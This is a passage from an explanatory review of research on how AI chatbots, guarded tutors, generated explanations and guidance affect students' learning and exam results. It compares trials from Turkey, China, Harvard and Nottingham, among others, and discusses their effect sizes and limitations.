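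The best estimate for fractions is a loss of 0.20 SD, the same as in the Turkish classes. The match is partly luck, since the people, tests and models were all different. But the second experiment shows that an open chatbot can lower scores on an unaided test even when its answers are right.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Of the 308 participants who had GPT-5 in the second experiment, 61% said afterward that they had mainly got answers from it, 27% that they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% that they had not used it. The logs show that most of the last group never sent a message.

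People who got answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. People who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, while the control group solved 77% and skipped 7%. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. From there, the answer group's solve rate fell by 11 percentage points and the hint group's rose by 5.

Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers is not necessarily causal, because participants chose how to use the model. It therefore does not establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful. The results of the people who ignored GPT-5 show how much such choices can matter. They solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, although both groups had worked through much the same problems without help. GPT-5 can hardly have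 improved the skills of people who did not use it. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and three easy problems were too coarse a test to detect the difference. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of people who asked for hints.

The hint group also did no better than the control group, which had practised alone, and the same was true of the Turkish classes that used the guarded tutor.

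### Homework over thirty months

The online sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the Turkish students used GPT-4 in four lessons. Strömberg and colleagues followed the same secondary students for months and found higher homework marks and lower exam marks after students took up AI. Their data come from one county in central China, where the share of students using generative AI rose from almost none in 2022 to around 80% in June 2025. Students reported the month they started using AI, and an online platform recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment.

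The losses fell mainly on the students who finished their homework fastest. According to the platform's timings, students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in less than 50 minutes, and 50% in less than 45. The fastest students scored about as well on homework as AI tools do on similar questions, but very poorly on exams. The AI users whose exam marks did not fall took 50 to 65 minutes, and they got better homework marks than non-users who took as long.

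These slower users had not been better students before they started using AI, so prior ability does not explain their exam results, but strict parenting might explain them. The comparison also cannot cover the students who work longest, because almost none of them used AI for long. According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, a newsletter essay on the study, Strömberg wrote in an email that only 20 AI users had ever averaged 75 minutes, each in a single month. Among non-users, those who took longest had the highest exam marks.

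The students' exam marks fell by 20%, which seems too large a drop to explain by lost homework time alone. They saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students learn more per hour from homework than from other study because it makes them practise retrieving what they know. They also suspect that students who outsource weekend homework do the same with smaller tasks during the week.

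Relative to how widely students' marks varied, the 20% loss in China was much larger than the 17% loss in Turkey, so it is misleading for the researchers to cite the similar percentages as support for their estimate. The loss was 1.4 SD in China, where students' monthly averages varied little, and only 0.2 SD in Turkey, where marks varied widely. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese averages cover seven to nine subjects, which evens out each student's good and bad results. But in mathematics alone the Chinese loss was still 0.84 SD, about four times the Turkish one.

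In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, calls the 1.4 SD effect extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. He also raises a possible alternative cause. In parts of China, many parents leave to work elsewhere, and their children's marks drop. If some of those children then turned to AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of their parents' absence. Strömberg and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that marks almost never fall so far for other reasons. Only five non-users in the whole sample lost more than 20% within six months. Other shocks are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they could explain some of it.

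The estimated loss also grows with use, from 5% for students who reported up to an hour of AI a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. This pattern would appear if AI caused the loss, but also if students who were losing interest in school used AI more. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### Lost practice, lower persistence and misjudged knowledge

Researchers have offered three explanations for why students do worse once the model is taken away. Students may have missed the practice that builds the skill, become less willing to keep trying, or misjudged what they know and so failed to study what they need to. All three can be true of the same student, but testing each one requires different data.

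Lost practice is the explanation with the most support. The Turkish students copied answers, and copying a correct method rather than a wrong one made no detectable difference to their exam scores. In China, the exam losses were concentrated among students whose homework time had fallen sharply. The test in the fraction experiments included a problem from the practice set, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Everyone in the control group had already faced it without help, while much of the other group had probably asked GPT-5 for the result. The delegation equations from Middlebury also predict a loss from missed practice, and programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI scored worse on an unaided test. Lost practice explains the reading experiment less well, because an adult is unlikely to learn much about reading from five multiple-choice questions.

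The evidence for lower persistence comes mainly from skip rates. A skipped fraction problem counted as unsolved, so the gap in solved problems includes both skipped problems and wrong answers. Extra skipping makes up about half of the gap in each of the three experiments. Giving up probably accounts for less of the harm than that, because some people would have got the skipped problems wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a few minutes of instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive.

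A loss of persistence may also matter less when something is at stake. The online participants lost nothing by skipping, but the Turkish exam counted towards students' grades. Students who had practised with the open chatbot scored lower on that exam than the control classes, even though they reported spending as long on it, so there is no sign that they gave up early. This suggests that their lower scores mostly reflected a loss of skill, although time spent is a crude measure of effort and was self-reported.

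After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had used the open chatbot gave about the same ratings as the control classes, despite their lower marks. Students who had used the guarded tutor rated their performance higher than the control classes rated theirs, though the two groups' marks were similar. They also asked students how many minutes of the exam they would give up for access to GPT-4. Students who had used the open chatbot offered about 2.2 minutes more than the control classes, and those who had used the guarded tutor offered about 3.7 minutes more.

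These beliefs probably did not lower the exam marks directly, since the exam came right after practice and left no time for revision. They matter later, because a student who has not noticed a gap has no reason to fill it or to change how she uses the chatbot. In China the exam marks fell gradually over about six months, which would make it harder for a student to connect the decline with AI. Teachers also lose a warning sign when homework marks rise while knowledge falls.

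*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a small study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), has attracted attention because it used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to Strömberg and colleagues' summary, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while writing and had more trouble recalling their own arguments. The recall result is consistent with lost practice. The brain recordings add little to it, because they show that writers did less mental work while ChatGPT did some of it. They are not evidence of lasting damage to the ability to think.

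### Minutes and months

Both randomised studies tested people within minutes of taking the model away, so the results are a poor guide to what those people will know a month later. The gap between the groups could close. People who have just lost a tool may need a few problems to get used to working alone again. In the later experiments the control group also lost a sidebar, which controls for the change on screen but not for the loss of a helper. One evening of ordinary homework might make up for a few skipped fraction problems.

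The gap could also widen. The benefit of effortful practice often appears only after a delay, so a test five minutes later may not capture all the harm from losing that practice. Losses in one topic might also make the next one harder to learn, but the Turkish trial didn't test this, because each exam covered the topic of that day's session.

The randomised evidence on later tests is limited and mixed. The Middlebury students showed no average loss after a week, but relatively few of them had delegated the whole essay. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse on a later test. They do not know whether the effects in their own experiments would last hours or days, or would build up with daily use.

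The only long-term evidence here comes from China, and it suggests that losses persist for as long as students keep using AI. By June 2025, AI users scored about 7% lower than non-users on the entrance exams for high school and college, after adjusting for their earlier results. Among students who had started at least two years before, the estimated loss was 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam. These exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI in the final spring had learned most of it without AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the monthly exams, because students sit each entrance exam only once and the researchers could not check whether the two groups' scores had followed the same trend beforehand.

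The loss on the monthly exams five months after students took up AI shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% in June 2025. It shrank just as much among the students who had started in October 2022, so a different kind of student joining later does not explain the change. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may be adapting. The study did not follow anyone who gave up AI, so it cannot show whether students recover after they stop using it.

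## Explanations on request

A student who copies an answer misses the reasoning behind it, which an explanation can supply. Suppose she thinks that rolling an even number and rolling a five on a die are independent events because they have nothing in common. A tutor can begin by applying the rule to her case. Two events are independent if the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances, which here is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The tutor can then fill in the step she missed, which is that no roll is both even and a five, so the chance of both is 0. The tutor can also correct her misconception by explaining that once she knows the roll is a five, she knows it isn't even, so the events are not independent.

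She still has to use the explanation. Only reading it is passive study in Chi and Wylie's sense, but testing whether "even" and "at most four" are independent makes her apply the rule herself. The product of their probabilities is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and two of the six numbers, 2 and 4, fit both descriptions, which is also 1/3. The events are independent even though they overlap, and a student who had only read the first explanation would probably get this wrong.

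A textbook author can check an explanation in advance but has to guess where readers will get stuck. A student using a language model can ask about the exact line she doesn't follow, but only if she notices that she doesn't follow it. According to UPF's *ChatGPT is useful for learning languages* (2025), a summary of research at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, the vast majority of a group of Chinese students who used ChatGPT to learn Spanish asked no follow-up question after its first reply. Those who didn't ask used it much like a textbook, but nobody had checked its explanations in advance.

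### Explanations prepared in advance

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an early trial comparing explanations from ChatGPT with explanations by people. The trial recruited adults between February and May 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Each person took a three-question test on one topic in algebra or statistics, worked through five practice problems and then retook the test. Two of the three groups could open an explanation of each practice problem. Berkeley undergraduates with tutoring experience wrote the explanations for one group, and ChatGPT 3.5 generated them for the other from the text of the problem alone. The control group found out whether each answer was right and could ask for the correct one, but got no explanation. The table shows the results for the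 274 people who finished.

| Help during practice | People | First test | Second test | Gain (points) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 1.9 | 5 min 40 s |
| Written by human tutors | 86 | 53.5% | 65.1% | 11.6 | 7 min 58 s |
| Written by ChatGPT | 98 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 | 8 min 13 s |

The ChatGPT group gained the most, but it also started lowest, partly because more of its members happened to be assigned college algebra, the hardest topic. Weighting the four topics equally corrects for this imbalance. The final scores are then 62.0% for the group with ChatGPT's explanations, 61.7% for the group with human tutors' explanations, and 54.4% for the control group.

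"Equivalent" in the title is still too strong. Gains from the two sets of explanations did not differ significantly (p = 0.416), but a trial with about 90 people in each group would usually miss a true difference of 0.2 SD. An earlier 77-person pilot by the same researchers had favoured the human explanations, though many people in the ChatGPT group had little room to improve because they had scored near the maximum before they started.

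In elementary algebra, the control group improved by 23 points, about as much as the group with human explanations, and all three groups finished between 82% and 84%. These adults had all finished high school, so they probably needed only a little practice to remember how to solve a simple equation. In the three harder topics, the control group's scores fell by 4 to 8 points, while people with ChatGPT's explanations improved by 10 to 19. This fits the idea that explanations help learners who are missing a step and add little for those who are only out of practice. But each topic had only about 16 to 28 people per group, and the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between topics in statistical tests.

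ChatGPT solved about a third of the problems incorrectly, but Bhandari removed those problems before the experiment, so nobody in this trial saw its mistakes. Checking took 38 seconds per explanation, while writing help for one problem by hand takes 11 to 25 minutes. Asking ChatGPT ten times and keeping the most common answer cut the error rate to 2% or less in algebra and 13% in statistics. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on problems like these, so screening would now remove far fewer problems.

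In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) studied when a learner should read an explanation. In their first experiment, 1,200 people practised high-school mathematics problems. Some had to attempt each problem before they saw the correct answer, and others saw the answer first. In each group, some people saw only the answer, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-4. Everyone then answered new but similar questions without help.

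People who had seen explanations did better on the test than people who had seen only answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried each problem first, but explanations also helped people who read them before trying anything. An attempt probably shows the learner which step she is missing, so she knows what to look for in the explanation. But requiring learners to wait for help can reduce the benefit. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a gain of 0.34 SD when students had a tutor throughout a reading session and only 0.13 SD when they had to read alone for ten minutes first.

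The researchers also tested two styles of explanation. Without special instructions, GPT-4 tended to give a correct but obscure formula. When instructed to act like a human tutor, it gave easier strategies, such as choosing a value for a number that the problem leaves unspecified. In an invented example, a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A formula gives the final price as (1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p² times the original, with p = 0.2. A student who assumes a starting price of $100 gets $120 and then $96, a fall of 4%. The easier style had a small advantage, but the evidence for it was only suggestive.

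Kumar and colleagues read how people had solved the test problems and found them using the strategies from the explanations. This is better evidence that explanations teach than just a higher score, since it connects the gain to what people had read. People who had seen explanations also felt that they had learned more and found the test easier. People learned more even from explanations with mistakes than from answers alone.

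In both trials, the researchers set the number of practice problems, and each explanation concerned a problem the person was already working on. Nobody talked with a language model, and the tests came minutes after the practice. The trials are therefore good evidence that a language model can write explanations worth reading, but weak evidence about how students use a chatbot when they study on their own.

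### A scripted tutor in college physics

The trial that AI tutoring enthusiasts cite most often did use conversation. For *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues built a tutor for an introductory physics course at Harvard and tested it on 194 students in autumn 2023. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*.

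The trial used a crossover design. One week, half the students studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other half studied it in class. The next week, the groups swapped and studied fluid flow. Each student served as their own comparison, which makes a trial of this size much more precise.

The comparison was demanding because active-learning classes usually teach more than lectures do. *DIY productive failure*, a study of a large biology course, describes such classes as alternating short periods of instruction with matching activities, such as worksheets and clicker questions. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers behind the comparison, told the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) that the physics course was already "very, very well taught".

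Kestin and colleagues designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class and scripted it in detail. General instructions told GPT-4, the model behind it, to keep replies short, give one step at a time and let students try before explaining more. The script also included a full worked solution to each question, so GPT-4 did not have to work out the physics itself. Students took the questions in order but at their own pace, and could ask about anything they did not understand.

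Students who used the tutor scored a median of 4.5 out of 5 on the test after the lesson, compared with about 3.5 after the class. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, while the class took 60. Kestin and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 SD. That range is wide, and a five-point test can't measure the size of a gain precisely when half the tutored students score 4.5 or more. In the 2024 version, the researchers wrote that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, but in the published abstract they wrote only "significantly more".

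These numbers come from two lessons in one course at one highly selective university, where about 70% of the students in the trial were women and most were in their second year. The tests covered what the lesson had just taught, and such tests tend to give large effects. The researchers did not test students weeks later, so we don't know whether the advantage lasted. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because students with the tutor were at home, alone and able to set their own pace, any of which could have helped. Students in a class of a hundred or more cannot stop the lesson to ask about a step, however good the teacher is.

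Kestin and colleagues recommend using the tutor to introduce difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problems and group projects. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the broader one their papers' titles suggest.

### Esperanto with ordinary ChatGPT

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson gave students a chatbot without a script, and those students learned no more than students who had no chatbot. They chose to teach Esperanto because hardly anyone has studied it, according to *AI in the Classroom* (2024), the plan they wrote before the experiment. Under the plan, students at the University of Nottingham would study written materials for 15 minutes, practice for about 20 minutes with a set of more than 50 questions, and then take a 15-question exam without notes or other help.

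The three groups differed only during practice. The control group could search the web, with AI sites blocked. The second group had a paid ChatGPT account. The third had the same account and brief written guidance that encouraged students to ask for examples and follow-up explanations instead of simply looking for answers. Franco and colleagues predicted that students with guidance would do best on the exam and those with ChatGPT alone would do worst.

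Neither prediction came true. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (2026), Franco and colleagues find no overall effect of access to AI among 572 students. Contractor and Reyes convert the differences from the control group to 0.04 SD for ChatGPT alone, a gain of less than a tenth of an exam question, and −0.12 SD for ChatGPT with guidance, a loss of about a quarter of a question.

With about 190 students in each group, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 0.2 SD. ChatGPT alone could therefore have produced a gain as large as the one measured at Middlebury a week after the session, but a gain of that size is unlikely for ChatGPT with guidance.

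Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than the control group. Those who pasted the questions into ChatGPT attempted more of them but did worse on the exam. The payments may have encouraged pasting. According to the plan, students earned £7 if they answered at least 20 practice questions correctly, even if ChatGPT had worked out the answers, and £1 for each correct answer on the exam. A student who earned the £7 by pasting could lose several marks on the exam and still earn more overall, though the researchers repeatedly told students that the exam mattered most. The link between pasting and poor results is only a correlation, and weaker students may have pasted more.

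The effects also varied among students. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from ChatGPT with guidance, as Franco and colleagues had predicted, and they were the least likely to paste in questions. The effects for men and for students with lower grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Dividing 572 students by treatment, sex and grades leaves small groups, so confirming this pattern would take a larger trial.

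Other trials suggest that guidance can work when it is much more extensive than a few written tips before a 20-minute practice session. Contractor and Reyes summarise an experiment by Hou and colleagues (2026), in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. Compared with students who had only the lecture slides, those who used an AI assistant with a structured framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 SD higher, and those who used the assistant without the framework scored 0.09 SD higher. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave econometrics students at a Chilean university an assistant built for their course. Guidance on how to use it shifted their conversations towards tutoring, and Gallegos concludes that better grades depended more on guidance and the quality of use than on whether students adopted the tool.

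The Esperanto result also differs from other research on language learning. *Does generative AI help students learn a foreign language?* (Pedro, 2026) discusses a pooled analysis of 48 controlled studies by Zhang and colleagues, in which the average effect of generative AI on learning a second language was 0.76 SD. Pedro warns that the quality of those studies is a problem, so the average is a weak reason to dismiss the Esperanto trial, which was preregistered and had 572 students.

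### Why the trials disagree

The four trials differ in several ways at once, and the table sets out the main ones.

| Trial | Source of explanations | Comparison group | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pardos and Bhandari | ChatGPT 3.5, checked in advance | Answers only | Five set problems | 17.0 points gained, against 1.9 |
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, written in advance | Answers only | Set problems | Better than answers only |
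| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4 with a script and solutions | Active-learning class | Set questions, own pace | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | Ordinary ChatGPT | Web search | As many as students chose | 0.04 and −0.12 SD |

Differences between the control groups explain part of the disagreement. In the two mathematics trials, the control group had no explanation, so almost any decent one could help them. The Nottingham control group had read a lesson and could look up whatever it had left unclear. Esperanto grammar is also unusually easy to look up because it is so regular, with nouns ending in -o, adjectives in -a and plurals in -j. But strong comparison groups can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Harvard tutor beat the strongest one.

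Study time explains less of the difference in results. Pardos and Bhandari's participants took about 40% to 45% longer when they had explanations, so the extra time may account for some of their gain. But students at Harvard learned more in less time, and every group at Nottingham had about the same amount of time.

The wider evidence does not support prepared content as the explanation, even though researchers had written or checked the material in all three successful trials. Preparation keeps errors out and keeps the conversation on the subject, but it does not make students think. The guarded tutor in Turkey also had correct solutions and notes for every problem, yet its students did no better on the exam than the control classes. At Middlebury, students learned more with plain GPT-4o.

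Differences in practice best fit these results. In the three successful trials, the researchers set the questions, so students got explanations in addition to practice. At Nottingham, students could use ChatGPT instead of practicing, and they attempted fewer questions. The kind of knowledge may matter too. Someone who understands a good method for one physics or algebra problem can use it on the next, but a beginner in a language also has to remember words and endings, which depends more on recalling them than on understanding why they are right.

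This account still needs two qualifications. The Nottingham students who pasted in questions attempted more of them but learned less, and the number of questions attempted is a poor measure of practice if ChatGPT is answering them. At Middlebury, students learned more with GPT-4o even though they wrote less, perhaps because reading and asking questions prepared them better for a test of facts and concepts.

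## Tutors that give hints and withhold answers

Students at Nottingham could let ChatGPT do their practice questions. Developers build guarded tutors to prevent that. A guarded tutor, like the one in Turkey, is typically an ordinary language model with standing instructions, a stored solution, and a list of common mistakes. It usually prompts students for their own attempt, gives increasingly specific hints, and ends with a check.

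### How a guarded tutor works

Suppose the problem is 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the model hidden standing instructions to stick to mathematics, ask for the student's work first and reveal at most one step at a time. The developer also stores the solution, 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and so x = 17, because the model might solve the problem incorrectly. A stored list of mistakes includes multiplying the x by 3 but not the 4, which gives 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and x = 9.

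A student asks for help solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, and the tutor asks what she has tried. She types her working, which ends in x = 9. Her answer matches one on the tutor's list of common mistakes, so the tutor can start with a vague hint and suggest putting 9 into both sides. She gets 15 on the left and 23 on the right, so she knows that something is wrong but not where. If she is still stuck, the tutor asks what the 3 in front of the bracket multiplies. Only in a third hint would the tutor tell her that it multiplies the 4 as well. She corrects the line and reaches x = 17. The tutor then gives her 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 to solve without hints, to check that she can now do it alone.

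A less willing student can get nearly all of the solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 out of the same tutor. He types that he has no idea how to start, and when the tutor asks him for 3 × 4, he types "idk". The tutor tells him that it is 12, so the left side is 3x − 12, and asks what he could subtract from both sides. He types a question mark, and the tutor tells him that subtracting 2x leaves x − 12 = 5. He adds 12 to 5 and has the answer. Every reply followed the rule of one step at a time, but the rule doesn't limit the number of hints, so the student only had to do one addition.

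A developer can require new work before each hint or cap the number of hints, but a cap also leaves a student who is really stuck without help. Giving the tutor longer instructions may not help either. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of AI tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, reports conflicting results. In a pilot with three AI tutors, students gained more when the tutors had short instructions. In later groups, students gained more when the instructions were long: 18.8 percentage points versus 15.3 with Claude Opus 5, and 19.2 versus 14.7 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. But those groups studied at different times, so the students may have differed.

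OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google and Anthropic offer similar general-purpose modes, called Guided Learning in Gemini and learning mode in Claude. All three steer the model towards questions and step-by-step help, as does Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor for schools. A study mode has no teacher's solution or list of mistakes for a given problem unless someone supplies them, and a student who wants the answer can switch back to the ordinary chatbot. Only one of the 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes use as a benchmark tested a study mode. Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD in Sierra Leone, but teachers led the lessons, so the result is weak evidence about students working alone at home.

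### Better homework, same exams

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, tested a guarded tutor called GPTutor at a large American university, in a discrete mathematics course that teaches students to write proofs. GPTutor combines a GPT-4o chatbot, instructed to ask questions and give partial hints, with a proof reviewer. The reviewer has the instructor's solutions, comments on a student's draft, and highlights the passages that need work. It does not hold a conversation, and students must write a draft before it can help them.

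The researchers randomly gave 77 volunteers access to GPTutor after the first midterm exam and 78 others access after the second. While only the first group had GPTutor, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher (p = 0.026). Once everyone had it, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer significant. On the second midterm, before the second group got access, the first group scored 2.3 points lower (p = 0.134). On the third, it scored 2.5 points higher (p = 0.283). Neither exam difference was significant, so the better homework did not lead to detectably better exam scores. The course let students use other resources for homework, so some of the second group may have been using ChatGPT before they got GPTutor.

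Two people checked 80 of the chatbot's sessions and agreed that it had withheld the answer in every one, as instructed. Some students still kept pressing it for solutions. Each additional 100 messages students sent the chatbot between the second and third midterms was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third, even among students with the same confidence and earlier score. Chen and colleagues found no such link for the proof reviewer. They compare using the chatbot to asking someone for the answer, and using the reviewer to handing in a draft for comments.

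The data only weakly support this comparison. Struggling students used both tools more, and one earlier exam score cannot account for everything that made them struggle. The estimate for the reviewer is also so uncertain that the tool's true effect could be negative. Students always received the two tools together, so the trial cannot show what either would have done alone.

### Hints on paper

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, tested hints without any chat. They printed everything because their study site, a high school in southwest China, bans smart devices in classrooms. Students marked the physics homework problems they had got wrong, and received the same problems again two days and seven days later. One group got three booklets: the problems, hints from a language model, and the workbook's answers. The hints explained the relevant principles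 and suggested a direction, but left out formulas and numbers. Students were supposed to try each problem, read the hint and try again, and then check the answer, but they had all three booklets, so nothing enforced that order.

A second group got the problems and the answers but no hints, and a third got nothing. This design is useful because the first two groups differ only in the hints. After five weeks, 121 students had complete results, including the school's ordinary physics exam. The group with hints scored 0.21 SD above the group with nothing, and the group with answers alone scored 0.05 SD above it. Neither effect was significant.

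Dai and colleagues emphasise that the weakest third of students gained 0.67 SD with hints, but the weakest students who had only the answers gained 0.74 SD, so the benefit probably came from redoing problems they had got wrong. The evidence for hints comes from the middle third, where students with hints scored about the same as the control group, while those with only the answers scored 0.54 SD below it. Each subgroup had between 10 and 17 students, and the researchers made six of these comparisons, so a large difference could easily arise by chance.

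A second experiment with 266 students made the help optional. Students could send in a problem and get hints, explanations or extra practice the next day, but fewer than half of those with access ever did. Average exam scores barely moved, by 0.03 SD for students who chose the type of help and 0.11 SD for those whose help the system chose. The top third gained 0.38 SD when they could choose. In interviews, five of six weaker students said they had only glanced at the help they received. Students who chose their own help also rated their ability to manage their own studying 0.27 SD lower than the control group did. Optional hints therefore seem to help students who already study well the most, although this evidence again comes from a subgroup.

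### Rules for students instead of limits on the model

The other approach lets the model give answers but teaches students to ask for more useful help. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group practised without a language model, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same model with training and weekly reminders. The training covered six habits: asking for the reasoning instead of the answer, asking about concepts, asking for one step at a time, practising actively, checking the model's replies, and using no help on tests.

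The training had a modest effect on behaviour. In transcripts of the practice sessions, trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules, and untrained students followed 2.4. The researchers then regrouped the students by what they had actually done, moving two students from each group to the other. The table shows the new groups' average scores out of 100.

| Assessment | No language model | Free use | Guided use |
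|---|---|---|---|
| Practice 4 (model available to the last two groups) | 51.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Quiz 4 (unaided) | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam, two weeks later (unaided) | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

Free users did best while they had the model, and guided users did best without it. But the analysis included only 37 of the 57 enrolled students, about 12 per group. Guided users scored about 14 points higher on the final exam than students with no model, with a margin of error from roughly 3 points lower to 31 points higher. The researchers also balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random, and regrouping students by behaviour introduces self-selection. Amanlou and colleagues present the results as a reason for a larger trial.

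Gallegos ran a larger study, with random assignment, in seven sections of a compulsory econometrics course in Chile. He built an assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions, and every student had access to it throughout. Before the 2025 midterm, he sent a random third of the students emails encouraging them to use it. Before the final exam, he drew a new random half and sent them three emails on how to use it, with advice to work step by step, prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and a reminder to check the answers.

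The first set of emails did not improve midterm scores. The second raised final exam scores by 0.21 SD and the pass rate by 12 percentage points. Scores rose on questions that required written reasoning, but there was no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions.

These results give much stronger evidence that guidance helps than that adoption does not. The first emails raised the share of students who used the assistant by only 11 percentage points. If using it had raised each new user's score by 0.5 SD, the average would have risen by about 0.06 SD, which is far too little to detect among 303 students. It is also unclear how the second emails worked. They raised the share of students who reported using the assistant mainly as a tutor by 10 points. If those students accounted for the whole gain, they would have improved by about 2 SD on average, which is implausible. The ready-made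 practice questions may have helped many other students, or the true effect may be smaller than 0.21 SD.

The largest effect comes from the construction engineering trial in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). None of the students had taken a construction course. The guided group worked through a five-step sequence of prompts that draws on generative learning theory, which holds that people learn by making their own connections between ideas. They scored 0.78 SD above students who had the AI assistant without the sequence. With about 32 students per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.5 SD either way. Guidance very likely helped these students, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

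Two other trials suggest that teaching students to prompt well is not enough to improve learning. *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 979 introductory programming students took one of four lessons on using AI as a tutor, ranging from less to more active on Chi and Wylie's scale. The more active lessons taught better prompting, but the four groups did not differ on the final exam. Because every group had a lesson, the trial doesn't show whether a lesson is better than none. *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) reports a study of 58 graduate robotics students, some of whom used an interface that helped them structure their questions to ChatGPT. These students did not clearly learn more than those who used ChatGPT freely. Students whose prompts more often sought understanding did learn more, but they chose those prompts themselves,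 so the prompts may not have caused the difference.

### Removing harm and adding learning

The table lists the six steering experiments that Contractor and Reyes count. Steered learners scored higher on later tests in four of them. An effect of 0.18 means that steered learners scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than learners who had the tool without steering. The last two columns compare each group with learners who had no AI. In the reading experiment, the learners without AI took notes, so there was no plain control group.

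| Experiment | Steering | Effect of steering | Steered, against no AI | Unsteered, against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish mathematics classes | Tutor withholds answers | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Iris, a programming tutor in Munich | Tutor gives hints in stages | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Hou and colleagues | Five-step prompts | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Gallegos | Emails with advice and prompts | 0.21 | No such group | No such group |
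| Esperanto at Nottingham | Brief written advice | −0.16 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Reading in secondary schools | Students must take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 | No plain control group | No plain control group |

Four out of six makes these results look more consistent than they are, because only the first two experiments changed how much the tool would reveal, while the others changed what students did with it.

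In the two exceptions, Iris and Nottingham, students who used ChatGPT without steering learned about as much as students with no AI, so there was no harm for steering to remove. In Turkey, the open chatbot had lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD, and withholding answers offset that loss almost exactly. The advice at Nottingham led fewer students to paste in the practice questions, but it did not improve exam scores. Iris and ChatGPT both helped students with a 90-minute programming exercise, but neither improved their scores on the unaided test that followed.

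These results and the GPTutor exams suggest that hints remove harm without adding learning, at least for tutors that only withhold answers. The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence because it was large enough to show that a gain of more than about 0.07 SD on the exam is unlikely. The samples in the Munich and Chinese trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

In the trials that found gains, students got more than a tutor that withheld answers. Gallegos's emails included prompts for generating new practice questions, and Hou and colleagues' sequence led students through their review step by step. The Harvard physics tutor, which did better than an active class, also gave one step at a time, but it taught a new topic through a planned series of questions. In Turkey, by contrast, the control classes had the same teacher, the same practice problems and their textbooks. The tutor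 added only hints, which may do little for a student who has already had a lesson and seen an example on the board. This explanation fits the results, but none of these trials varied the hints and the extra practice separately.

The benefit of a guarded tutor therefore depends on what students would use without it. On this evidence, a school that can keep AI out of practice sessions gains little from a tutor that only withholds answers. If students would otherwise use an open chatbot for the same work, the 0.18 SD difference in Turkey is the more relevant figure, provided they do not go back to the open chatbot when the guarded tutor withholds an answer.

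## Studying and criticising generated examples

A student who gives up on a guarded tutor and gets a complete solution from an open chatbot can still learn by studying the solution instead of copying it. She is then using it as a worked example, and beginners often learn more from worked examples than from struggling with the same problems alone. How much she learns depends on what she does with the solution and whether it is correct.

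### Worked examples before language models

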